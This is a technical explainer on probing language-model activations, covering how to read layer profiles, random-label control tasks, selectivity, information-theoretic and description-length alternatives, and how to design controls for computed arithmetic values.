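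The relative labels are also easier to predict from the moves alone. Before a disc is first flipped, its label depends only on whether it was played an odd or even number of moves ago. This may partly explain why a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer Othello-GPT in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) instead matched the representations of larger models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to board positions without labelled pairs, with an accuracy of up to 99%.

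### Reading a profile

Probe scores across layers at one position, or across positions at one layer, form a profile. Four profile shapes are common, and each has at least two explanations.

| Shape | What the network may have done | What else gives the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in the first layers | Computed the value quickly | The probe works out the value from inputs that have just arrived |
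| Rises only in later layers | Needed several steps to compute it | Attention brought the inputs to this position late |
| Peaks at one position | Collected the value there | This is the only position where one input is easy to read |
| Flat across layers | Computed the value earlier and kept it | The probe reads something correlated with the value, such as one input digit |

It helps to train the same kind of probe on each input and report its scores next to those for the intermediate value. If an input and the value become readable at the same layer, the rise in the value's probe accuracy is weak evidence that the network computed anything there.

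### A flat profile in column addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* studies Olmo-3-7B with 7,744 probes across all layers, columns, targets and token positions. It compares the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with the final version. The table shows probe accuracy for the carries, averaged over the 32 layers.

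| Target and position | Majority baseline | After fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column, end of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry into a column, two thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Carry into a column, answer digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Carry out of a column, end of prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Carry out of a column, two thirds through the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
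| Carry out of a column, answer digits | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probe scores were fairly stable across layers but varied across token positions once the baseline was subtracted. The paper describes them as stable across both. The probes scored 14 to 18 points above the baseline at the end of the prompt, but only 0 to 4 points above it two thirds of the way through the reasoning, so they recovered almost nothing about the carry there. One likely reason is that this later position falls at a different stage of the calculation in every problem.

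The choice of baseline also matters for the digits of the sum. The study's main graph marks uniform chance, which is 10% for a digit, so scores above 10% look like evidence that the activations encode the digit, even when they are below the majority baseline.

The carry probes' scores at the end of the prompt reflect real information, but that information could be just one operand digit. Suppose both digits in a column are random and no carry comes in. If one digit is 9, the column produces a carry nine times out of ten, and if it is 0, the column never does. A probe that read only that digit and guessed the likelier outcome would be right 75% of the time. The figure would differ somewhat for this study's problems, which are balanced by number of carries. Still, the carry probes averaged no better than 75%, so their scores don't show whether the model had computed any carries by the end of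 the prompt.

### Digits that become readable when the model has to output them

Baeumel and colleagues found a much sharper contrast in their small addition models. They trained four versions of a four-layer transformer, one for each combination of input and output format, with numbers either split into digits or kept as one token. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so 347 + 231 became 743 + 132 = 875. They probed the model's state at "=", just before its first output.

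In the two versions that wrote one digit at a time, linear probes could read the units digit, which came first, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance at every layer. In the two versions that wrote the whole sum as one token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The input format of the operands made little difference. Baeumel and colleagues explain these results with the minimal computation hypothesis, that a model computes what its next output token requires because training does not directly reward it for computing more.

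A further test reversed the digit order, so that the models wrote the hundreds digit first, as in ordinary notation. To get that digit right, a model needs to know whether the tens column produces a carry. In the versions that wrote one digit at a time, probes could now read the later digits above chance in the last layer, the tens more accurately than the units. This is what one would expect if the models worked ahead only as far as the carry required.

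The contrast between output formats is good evidence that the format changes what a probe can read at "=". It is weaker evidence that the network had already computed the digits of the sum, because a model that must write the whole sum at once also has to bring all the operand digits to that position. Comparing these probes with probes trained on the operands would show whether the network had computed the digits by then or had only gathered the operands.

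Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment using probes with a 64-unit hidden layer. In the version that read whole numbers and wrote digits, these probes read the tens and hundreds above chance in the two middle layers, where the linear probes had found nothing. They attribute this to the probe solving part of the addition itself, since the signal was gone by the last layer. That is plausible, but training the same probe on random labels would have measured how much it could learn by itself.

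### Running sums in multiplication

Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires a longer chain of intermediate values. With the digits numbered from the right, starting at 0, column k has the running sum

t(k) = r(k−1) + Σ a(i) · b(j), over all i + j = k.

Here r(k−1) is the carry from the previous column. The result digit and the next carry follow from t(k) as in column addition. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry from the 10, so the result is 408.

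In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small two-layer transformers. They trained one on problems with written steps, removing a few steps at a time until only the answer was left, and it reached 100% accuracy. They trained the other on questions and answers alone, and its accuracy stayed below 1%. At each answer digit, they fitted a linear regression to predict the running sum from the second layer's activations between its attention and its MLP. For columns k = 2 to 6, the probe's average error was much smaller in the successful model.

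The failing model is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture and was trained on the same multiplications. But it doesn't show how accurate a probe could be using the digits alone, because the failing model may not move the necessary digits to the answer position. Bai and colleagues changed single operand digits and found that the failing model's middle answer digits did not respond to the earlier digits as they should, while the successful model's did.

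A linear regression can predict products fairly well from copied digits alone, since a weighted sum of two random digits explains 83% of the variance of their product. In a column with four products, always guessing the mean gives errors with a standard deviation of about 40, and a regression on separate copies of the digits reduces this to about 16.5. The probe's error in the successful model has to be well below 16.5 to suggest that the network multiplied anything. Bai and colleagues also found that attention heads in that model's first layer output weighted sums of the codes for two digits, which are copies of this kind.

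The other experiment gives stronger evidence that running sums help. It added a second objective to ordinary training, in which a linear regression had to predict the running sum from the model's states. A model trained this way learned the multiplication without any written steps. Training a model to represent running sums is therefore enough to make the task learnable, although the model trained on written steps may have found another solution.

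### A value readable at many positions

Some models do extra computation in a series of vectors before they answer, without turning those vectors into words. Researchers call this latent chain-of-thought. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), Liang and Pan studied a three-layer transformer with six such vectors between a start marker and an end marker. Its task was to compute

s2 = x1 · x2 + 1 (mod 50), then s3 = s2 · x3 + 1 (mod 50).

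For the inputs 6, 9 and 3, the intermediate value s2 is 5 and the answer s3 is 16. Probes could read s2 at the start marker after the second layer and in all six vectors, with accuracy approaching 100%, compared with 2% by chance. They mostly could not read the last input, x3, in those vectors, but could read it again at the end marker and at the position of the answer. This suggests that the intermediate value and the last input take separate routes.

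However, the probes' training and test data may overlap. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs of x1 and x2, and the data was split at random, with about 3,200 examples used for training. If the inputs are evenly distributed, around three quarters of the test examples repeat a pair from training.

Interventions on the same states showed a very different pattern from the probes. Liang and Pan patched activations between pairs of problems with the same x3 but different values of s2. Patching the start marker made the model give the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. This fell to 80.1% at the first vector, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth, although probes could still read s2 there.

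Part of the reason is that several positions hold the same value. Blocking the answer position from reading the markers and all six vectors reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Accuracy was 97% when only the second vector was readable and 28% when only the sixth was. The sixth vector can therefore supply some information about s2, but replacing it has no effect while earlier vectors supply the original value.

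In problems with four or more steps, probes could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values. Liang and Pan attribute this to the modulus, 50. Because 50 is not prime, multiplying can erase differences between earlier values, so the model needs less of the history to get the answer right. For example, if the next input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any nonzero number keeps different values distinct. The model's accuracy fell in that setting, and the intermediate values became harder or impossible for the probes to read. An unreadable value can therefore mean that the model didn't need it or that the model failed at the task.

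### Why a peak does not date the computation

The layer with the highest probe accuracy may not be the layer where the network computes the value, and Parley's experiments with an artificial grammar show one reason why. The probes had to identify hidden symbols, each with eight possible values, that had generated groups of tokens in a 27-token sentence. For the symbol behind the first nine tokens, for example, the probe read the state at token 9, the first position where the model had seen the whole group.

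Probe accuracy for the highest-level symbol levelled off around the middle of the network in both a 6-layer and a 12-layer model. The layer at which accuracy rises therefore does not equal the number of steps the computation requires, since that number would be the same for both models. Training does not favor computing the symbol in earlier layers, so the deeper model can spread the computation over more of them.

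How probe accuracy changes across layers also depends on what else the model has to work out. Parley trained a three-layer model on sentences that all had the same tree structure, and the model needed one layer for each level of the grammar. When the structure varied, probes for the final token kept improving through the second half of the 6- and 12-layer models, after the highest-level symbol had become readable. This is consistent with a network that first works out the structure and then uses it to narrow down the next token.

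Parley also applied the probes at four stages of training. The hidden symbols became readable one after another, each at the stage where the model's predictions improved in the way that knowing the symbol would allow. If the probes had simply computed the symbols from the tokens, they should have done about as well on an early checkpoint, which has the same architecture and reads the same tokens. The change over training is therefore better evidence of learned computation than any of the profiles across layers.

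Even in a single model, the layer where probe accuracy peaks can be far from the layer that computes the value. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote unless a later layer cancels it, so a value computed at layer 5 may still be readable at layer 25, and small differences in the surrounding activity can determine which layer scores highest. The network may also have held the value earlier in a form the probe couldn't read, as with the colours in Othello, or computed it at another position and copied it over. The first layer where accuracy clearly exceeds the baseline is more informative than the peak, but it only shows where the value becomes readable in the form the probe tests.

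### Which comparisons the studies ran

The studies differ most in what they set beside the probe's score.

| Value | Baseline for guessing | Comparison with another network or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Always guessing "empty" | Untrained network |
| Carries and digits in addition | Most common class | Two stages of training |
| Digits at "=" | Uniform chance | Four combinations of input and output format, two digit orders |
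| Running sum in multiplication | None reported with the main result | Model that failed to learn the task |
| Intermediate values modulo 50 | Uniform chance | Different numbers of steps and different moduli |
| Hidden symbols of a grammar | Uniform chance | Four stages of training, two depths |

The probing procedures for addition, the digits at "=", the values modulo 50 and the grammar include no control with random labels. This control matters most for the values modulo 50, because the test set repeats many pairs from training, and for the probes at "=" that have a hidden layer. For the carries and the running sums, the more important missing baseline is a probe trained on the operand digits, since a linear map can predict these values fairly well from the digits alone.

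## Random-label control tasks and what selectivity measures

A probe with thousands of weights can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the network computes. To estimate how much this ability contributes to its accuracy on the real task, researchers train the same probe on a control task with random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

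### How many arbitrary labels a linear probe can fit

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a linear classifier can split a set of points into two classes. There are 2ⁿ ways to give each of n points one of two labels. A classifier with m adjustable weights, including its constant, can reproduce exactly

C(n, m) = 2 × [binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, m−1)]

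of them, where binom(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of a. This result is known as Cover's counting theorem. It holds for points in *general position*. For a classifier with a constant, this means that no m of the vectors are linearly dependent once each has a 1 appended to it.

The four corners of a square are in general position, and a straight line has three weights, so by the formula a line can separate the classes in 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

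Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. For some splits of the first n points, the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Each of these splits becomes two. Every other split already determines the new point's side, so it stays one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so C(n, m−1) splits double, and

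C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1).

Applying this step repeatedly gives the formula.

When n is at most m, the sum includes every term, so the classifier can fit all 2ⁿ labellings. When n is 2m, it can fit exactly half. For a linear probe on a residual stream of width 4,096, with a constant term, m is 4,097. The probe can therefore fit any two-class labelling of up to 4,097 points, and half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The fraction it can fit drops sharply around 8,194 points, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400.

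A ten-class probe can fit up to 4,097 points exactly, just as a two-class probe can, because each of its ten rows of weights can match its own yes-or-no labels. This is why training accuracy was uninformative in the earlier worked example, where each probe trained on about 4,000 prompts.

Real activations are not always in general position. At the token for k in that example, k is the only input so far that varies between prompts, so 4,000 prompts produce at most 100 different vectors. Many prompts then share a vector but have different labels, and no probe can fit them all.

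Fitting random labels also doesn't mean a probe can predict new ones. Cover calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and some put it in the other. For random labels that a linear probe of this width can fit, his formula gives about 98% ambiguous points after 8,194 training examples and about half after 12,300.

### Random labels that repeat

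Testing on held-out examples therefore removes much of the problem. If a researcher shuffles the labels among the examples (a *shuffled-label control*), nothing the probe learns in training helps on the test set, so its accuracy there should stay near chance.

But most datasets repeat their inputs. The word "the" appears in both training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise its label during training and reproduce it at test time. The same can happen with operand pairs unless the researcher keeps all copies of each pair in the same split.

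Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to measure this kind of memorising. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task, but each word type gets a label independently at random (*randomness*) and keeps it in every context (*structure*). This makes it a *fixed random-label control*.

For part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to assign one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective, to each word in a sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew one tag C(v) for each word type v, using the frequencies of the real tags so that both tasks had a similar balance of labels. The control labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are then

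C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).

If the random draw labels "dog" an adverb, the word keeps that label in every sentence. To succeed, the probe must identify each word from its activation vector and memorise the word's label. A probe that only memorises can score at most the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Control tasks can use positions in the sentence as labels instead of a fixed list of tags. Hewitt and Liang's other real task was to predict the position of the word that a given word depends on grammatically, so its control randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

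For either task,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context and two layers above it that use it. They trained the probes on the first context-dependent layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. The table shows their results for parts of speech, in percent.

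| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The first three probes score almost the same on the real task. On the control task, the probe with one hidden layer scores more than 20 points higher than the linear probe, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from memorising.

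Counting arguments help explain the gap. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit about 2,050 arbitrary two-class labels before most labellings become impossible. For networks with one hidden layer of on-off units, *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* (Kowalczyk, 1993) derived a maximum of twice the input dimension for each hidden unit. With 1,000 units, that is about two million labels, more than twice the number of words in the training set. Hewitt and Liang's probes used a different type of unit, so this is only a rough guide. The linear probe's 71.2% is still high for its size, probably because a few frequent words make up a large part of any text.

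Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these probes detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them. If so, the probes did the combining, and the error gives a misleading picture of ELMo.

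### Which restrictions raised selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting a probe. Their effects depended on the task.

| Restriction | Parts of speech | Grammatical dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hidden units, or weight matrix of lower rank | Raised selectivity at little cost in accuracy | Same, with about 50 units |
| Fewer training sentences | Raised selectivity | Reduced accuracy on the real task too much |
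| Weight decay (an L2 penalty) | Raised selectivity at some strengths | Especially effective, again only at some strengths |
| Dropout (setting random inputs or units to zero during training) | No consistent gain for probes with hidden layers | Large gain for the linear-style probe, mixed results for the others |
| Early stopping | Little effect | Raised selectivity for probes with hidden layers |

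The table has five rows because limiting rank and limiting hidden units are separate methods for different probes. The most surprising result was the weak effect of dropout, which was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. On parts of speech, a dropout rate of 0.4 lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

For dependencies, the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix. Its selectivity was 6.6 by default and 16.7 with dropout. The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default figure, but its results table lists it under dropout. Hewitt and Liang chose weight decay for this probe by hand, but it gave a selectivity of only 7.9, which contradicts their statement that their choices beat dropout in every case.

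The most accurate dependency probes had hidden layers even after this tuning. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer such a probe when a linear one misses information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Selectivity is then only one consideration in choosing a probe.

### Two layers in opposite orders

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, but the second layer had higher selectivity.

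| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer is 0.6 points worse on the real task and 6.0 points worse on the control task, so its selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily there, which helps with the control task. It also helps with the real task, because many words nearly always have the same tag. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

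This is a plausible explanation for parts of speech. They also say the second layer's advantage is consistent across all probes and both tasks, but in their results for the bilinear dependency probe, the first layer scores higher (6.7 versus 6.2).

Selectivity can also rise across a transformer's layers without the real value becoming easier to read, if the input becomes harder to identify in deeper layers. Reporting accuracy on both the real task and the control task shows which accuracy has changed.

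### The lookup-table objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to both the design of the control task and the aim of choosing a selective probe. The best solution to the control task, they point out, is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the training label for any word it has seen and the most common tag for any other. Its accuracy is

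1 − (share of new words) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag).

If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, a lookup table that memorises the control tags and guesses the most common one for new words scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4%. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language. They also object that the control removes all ambiguity by always giving a word the same tag, even one like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English.

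The first part of this objection describes the control's purpose. Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a probe can learn only by memorising, and they give the same ceiling. Whether to penalise memorising depends on the claim. For parts of speech, the link between a word and its usual tag is part of what one might want to find. For an intermediate value such as b = d1 + d2, though, a table of sums stored in the probe's weights is no evidence that the network added anything.

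The second argument concerns what a probe should measure. Pimentel and colleagues define the aim as estimating the *mutual information* between the label T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the representation. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate of H(T | R), however complex the probe is. In this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

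In place of random labels, they propose a *control function* c, which removes some of the information from the representation and leaves the labels alone. Their control functions discard the context and keep only the identity of the word. The *information gain* is what the full representation adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The estimate for multilingual BERT used fastText embeddings as the control, which give each word the same vector in every sentence.

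| Language and task | Bits left after reading fastText | Bits left after reading BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, parts of speech | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean, parts of speech | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, parts of speech | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| English, type of dependency | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because discarding information cannot add any. Negative estimates arose because the probes had limited training data and did not reach the best possible loss. In practice, the estimates reflect both how much information each representation contains and how easily a probe can learn from it.

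Pimentel and colleagues identify the main difficulty with their own definition. If every sentence gives a different set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language, not the network. The same problem arises in arithmetic, where copies of the operands already determine their sum. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should measure *ease of extraction*, or how readily a probe can extract the information, which is close to what researchers who prefer simple probes already wanted to measure.

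### How far the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a probe's expected loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. H(T) is the same for every probe and every representation, so a low loss alone doesn't show whether the representation has a lot of information about the label, the probe has learned the task well, or both.

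They then measure selectivity in terms of loss instead of accuracy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. This difference estimates I(T; R) with an error of

KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + constant,

where p_c and q_c are the corresponding probabilities for the control. The error of the information gain has the same form without the constant. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that, with ideal randomisation, random labels and randomised representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe.

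Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. But in Hewitt and Liang's control, each word always gets the same label, so a representation that identifies the word also contains information about the label. This information cancels out when a researcher compares probes on one representation, because it is the same for all of them. It can differ between layers, so the derivation doesn't show that the criteria agree when a researcher compares layers.

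Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on multilingual BERT and compared how the two criteria ranked them. They report that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They justify this description by comparing the figures with the correlations between accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. The two criteria therefore agree about as well as two versions of the same criterion do, though the agreement is weak in both cases. The criteria agree more clearly on general advice. A small weight decay helped, and training beyond 24,000 steps brought little improvement. Smaller probes were usually better, although a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat a linear probe.

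### Random labels also test the representation

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe can learn. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be about the same on any representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 by training the same probes on the original model and on a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
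|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Linear | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Two-layer perceptron | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Two-layer perceptron | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

The last two rows show their own method, prompting. They add the word in question to the end of the text and train a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors that steers GPT-2 towards outputting the tag, instead of attaching a classifier. On the random model, prompting is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the prefix learns little by itself. Prompting is therefore the best of the three methods when judged by the random model, but it has the lowest selectivity on the trained model.

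Li, Cotterell and Sachan resolve this by dropping the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When they randomised the model, control accuracy fell for all three methods, by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the perceptron. GPT-2's training did not include the random tags, but it produced vectors from which a probe can identify words, which is what the control requires. Each probe made only one pass through the data, so some of the drop may reflect slower learning on the random model.

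The direction of the change depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe's control accuracy on this network was 75.7%, higher than on either trained layer, probably because the untrained network left word identity easy to read. Networks with random weights are a separate control, used to measure how much training has contributed.

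### Description length instead of accuracy

Accuracy on the control task is also a poor measure of how difficult the labels were for the probe to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is short when the labels have a strong, simple relation to the representations. Random labels need a long message even when the probe can eventually learn them.

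Suppose that Alice has the representations and the labels, and Bob has only the representations. If both have the same probe, Alice can send a label to which it gives probability p in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and one with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and sending him all its weights would be expensive. *Online coding* avoids this by letting both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

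1. They agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. With 45 tags, that is 5.49 bits each.
3. Both now have these labels, so each trains the same probe on the first block. Alice uses its probabilities to encode the second.
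4. Both train a new probe on the first two blocks, and Alice uses it to encode the third. They continue until Alice has sent everything. The last probe trains on half the data and encodes the other half.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1)), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A probe that predicts well after a few examples saves bits on every later block. The procedure needs ten training runs of an ordinary probe and no new type of model.

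Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Length, real | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

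Without a probe, the roughly 950,000 training tags would take about 5.2 million bits to encode, over fifty times as many as the real tags take with a probe on the first contextual layer. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is −2.6 points. This can happen because the random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag sometimes depends on context, which these vectors leave out. The random tags still take 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones, so codelength separates the two tasks.

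Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of depth and width on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The ranking of the two contextual layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, with 97.48% against 97.31% in one run and 97.38% against 97.48% in another.

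They repeated the measurement with a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Each weight has a range of likely values instead of a single value, and a weight that can vary without harming the predictions needs few bits. Training minimises the total bits for the weights and the labels, and prunes units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights need. On the first contextual layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. The codelengths were 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the random tags, close to the online results.

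This agreement explains why two of Hewitt and Liang's restrictions worked for parts of speech. Limiting the number of training sentences or hidden units hurts a probe that has to store many unrelated labels, but hardly affects one that can rely on a simple rule. Codelength measures the same difference without a search for the right limit. It is also one way to measure ease of extraction, as Pimentel and colleagues called for.

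The first contextual layer ranks ahead of the second by codelength for the real tags, but behind it by selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity also takes the control task into account. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength gives 419 for the first layer and 602 for the second, which puts the second ahead, as selectivity does. The codelengths for the real tags are the right comparison for finding the layer where tags are easiest to learn. The control is useful when the concern is that a probe is relying on word identity.

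### High selectivity without computation

Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same representation and dataset. If two probes are equally accurate on the real task but one is much worse at memorising random labels, that probe's accuracy is easier to attribute to a real relation between activations and labels. Researchers can also compare layers by selectivity, as long as they report the control accuracies and remember that these depend on the layer as well as the probe.

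A selectivity of 26 points can mean different things in different studies, because control accuracy rises when inputs repeat more often and falls when the test set contains many new inputs. With no repeated inputs, even a very large probe would score near chance on the control task and would look highly selective.

High selectivity also doesn't show that the network computed the value. If a state holds only d1 and d2, each along its own direction, a linear regression for their sum, b, has an R² of 1, because addition is linear. Suppose the control task gives a random number to each of the 2,500 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 49, the arithmetic equivalent of giving each word a random tag. The regression has only two weights and a constant, so it can memorise almost nothing, and its R² on the random labels is close to 0. Selectivity is therefore close to 1, although the network has only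 copied its inputs. Description length is misleading in the same way, because the regression can learn to add from a few examples.

Conversely, selectivity can be low even when the network has computed b. A network may add the digits and store the sum, while the same state also holds a separate code for each pair of operands. A linear probe would then do well on both tasks.

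## Building control tasks for computed values and reporting selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. An intermediate value such as a sum doesn't belong to any one word, so a researcher building a similar control has to decide which inputs get the random labels. It also matters whether those inputs recur in the test set. Studies make these choices differently but report the results under the same name, selectivity.

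### Two controls with different purposes

With the shuffled-label control, held-out accuracy stays near chance whether the probe has a hundred weights or a million, so the control does not measure the probe's capacity. It tests the procedure for leakage, because a probe that beats chance on held-out shuffled labels must have had access to information it should not have had.

With the fixed random-label control, the score does depend on the probe's capacity, and also on how easily the probe can identify the type of input (a word, say, or an operand pair) from the state. This only works for types that occur in both training and test data. If a share r of the test examples has a type that also occurs in training, a probe that only memorises can score at most about

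r + (1 − r) × chance.

In Liang and Pan's task with values modulo 50, r is about 0.74 if the type is the pair of the first two inputs, so the ceiling is about 74%. Their probes reached close to 100%, which is higher than memorising pairs alone could achieve. When r is 0, the ceiling equals chance, and the control no longer measures capacity.

Confusing the two controls makes a result look stronger than it is. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a small neural network to predict whether two countries share a border from a language model's representations of their names. Across six models, accuracy was 0.81 to 0.87 on the real labels and 0.49 to 0.52 on permuted labels. They reported the difference, 0.30 to 0.37, as selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense. But even a probe that had memorised a lot about individual countries would score about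 0.5 on permuted labels. Islands have few or no land borders and China has many, so a probe can beat chance by storing one number per country. A better control would permute the countries on the map, so that each name gets another country's borders and keeps them in every pair.

### What a shuffle detects and what it misses

When a probe trained on shuffled labels scores above chance, the cause is usually simple, such as scoring the probe on its own training examples or using test labels to choose the layer or the penalty.

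The shuffled score is less useful as a substitute for the majority baseline. In *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models*, Ge, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes its reasoning in chunks, deletes each finished chunk and carries only four vectors, called registers, to the next. They gave it chains of additions and subtractions and trained linear probes on the registers. They split the data by problem and shuffled the training labels 20 times.

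| Target | Real labels | Most common class | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next operation | 80.0% | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Sign of the running total | 90.0% | 62.0% | 43.3% |
| Sign of the final answer | 94.1% | 52.9% | 48.7% |

The shuffled score is below the majority baseline in every row because a probe fitted to noise doesn't reliably guess the most common class. For the sign of the running total, it is below 50%, probably because the less common sign in the test problems was the more common one in training. That would push an uninformed probe towards the wrong guess. The real score should therefore be compared with the higher of the two baselines.

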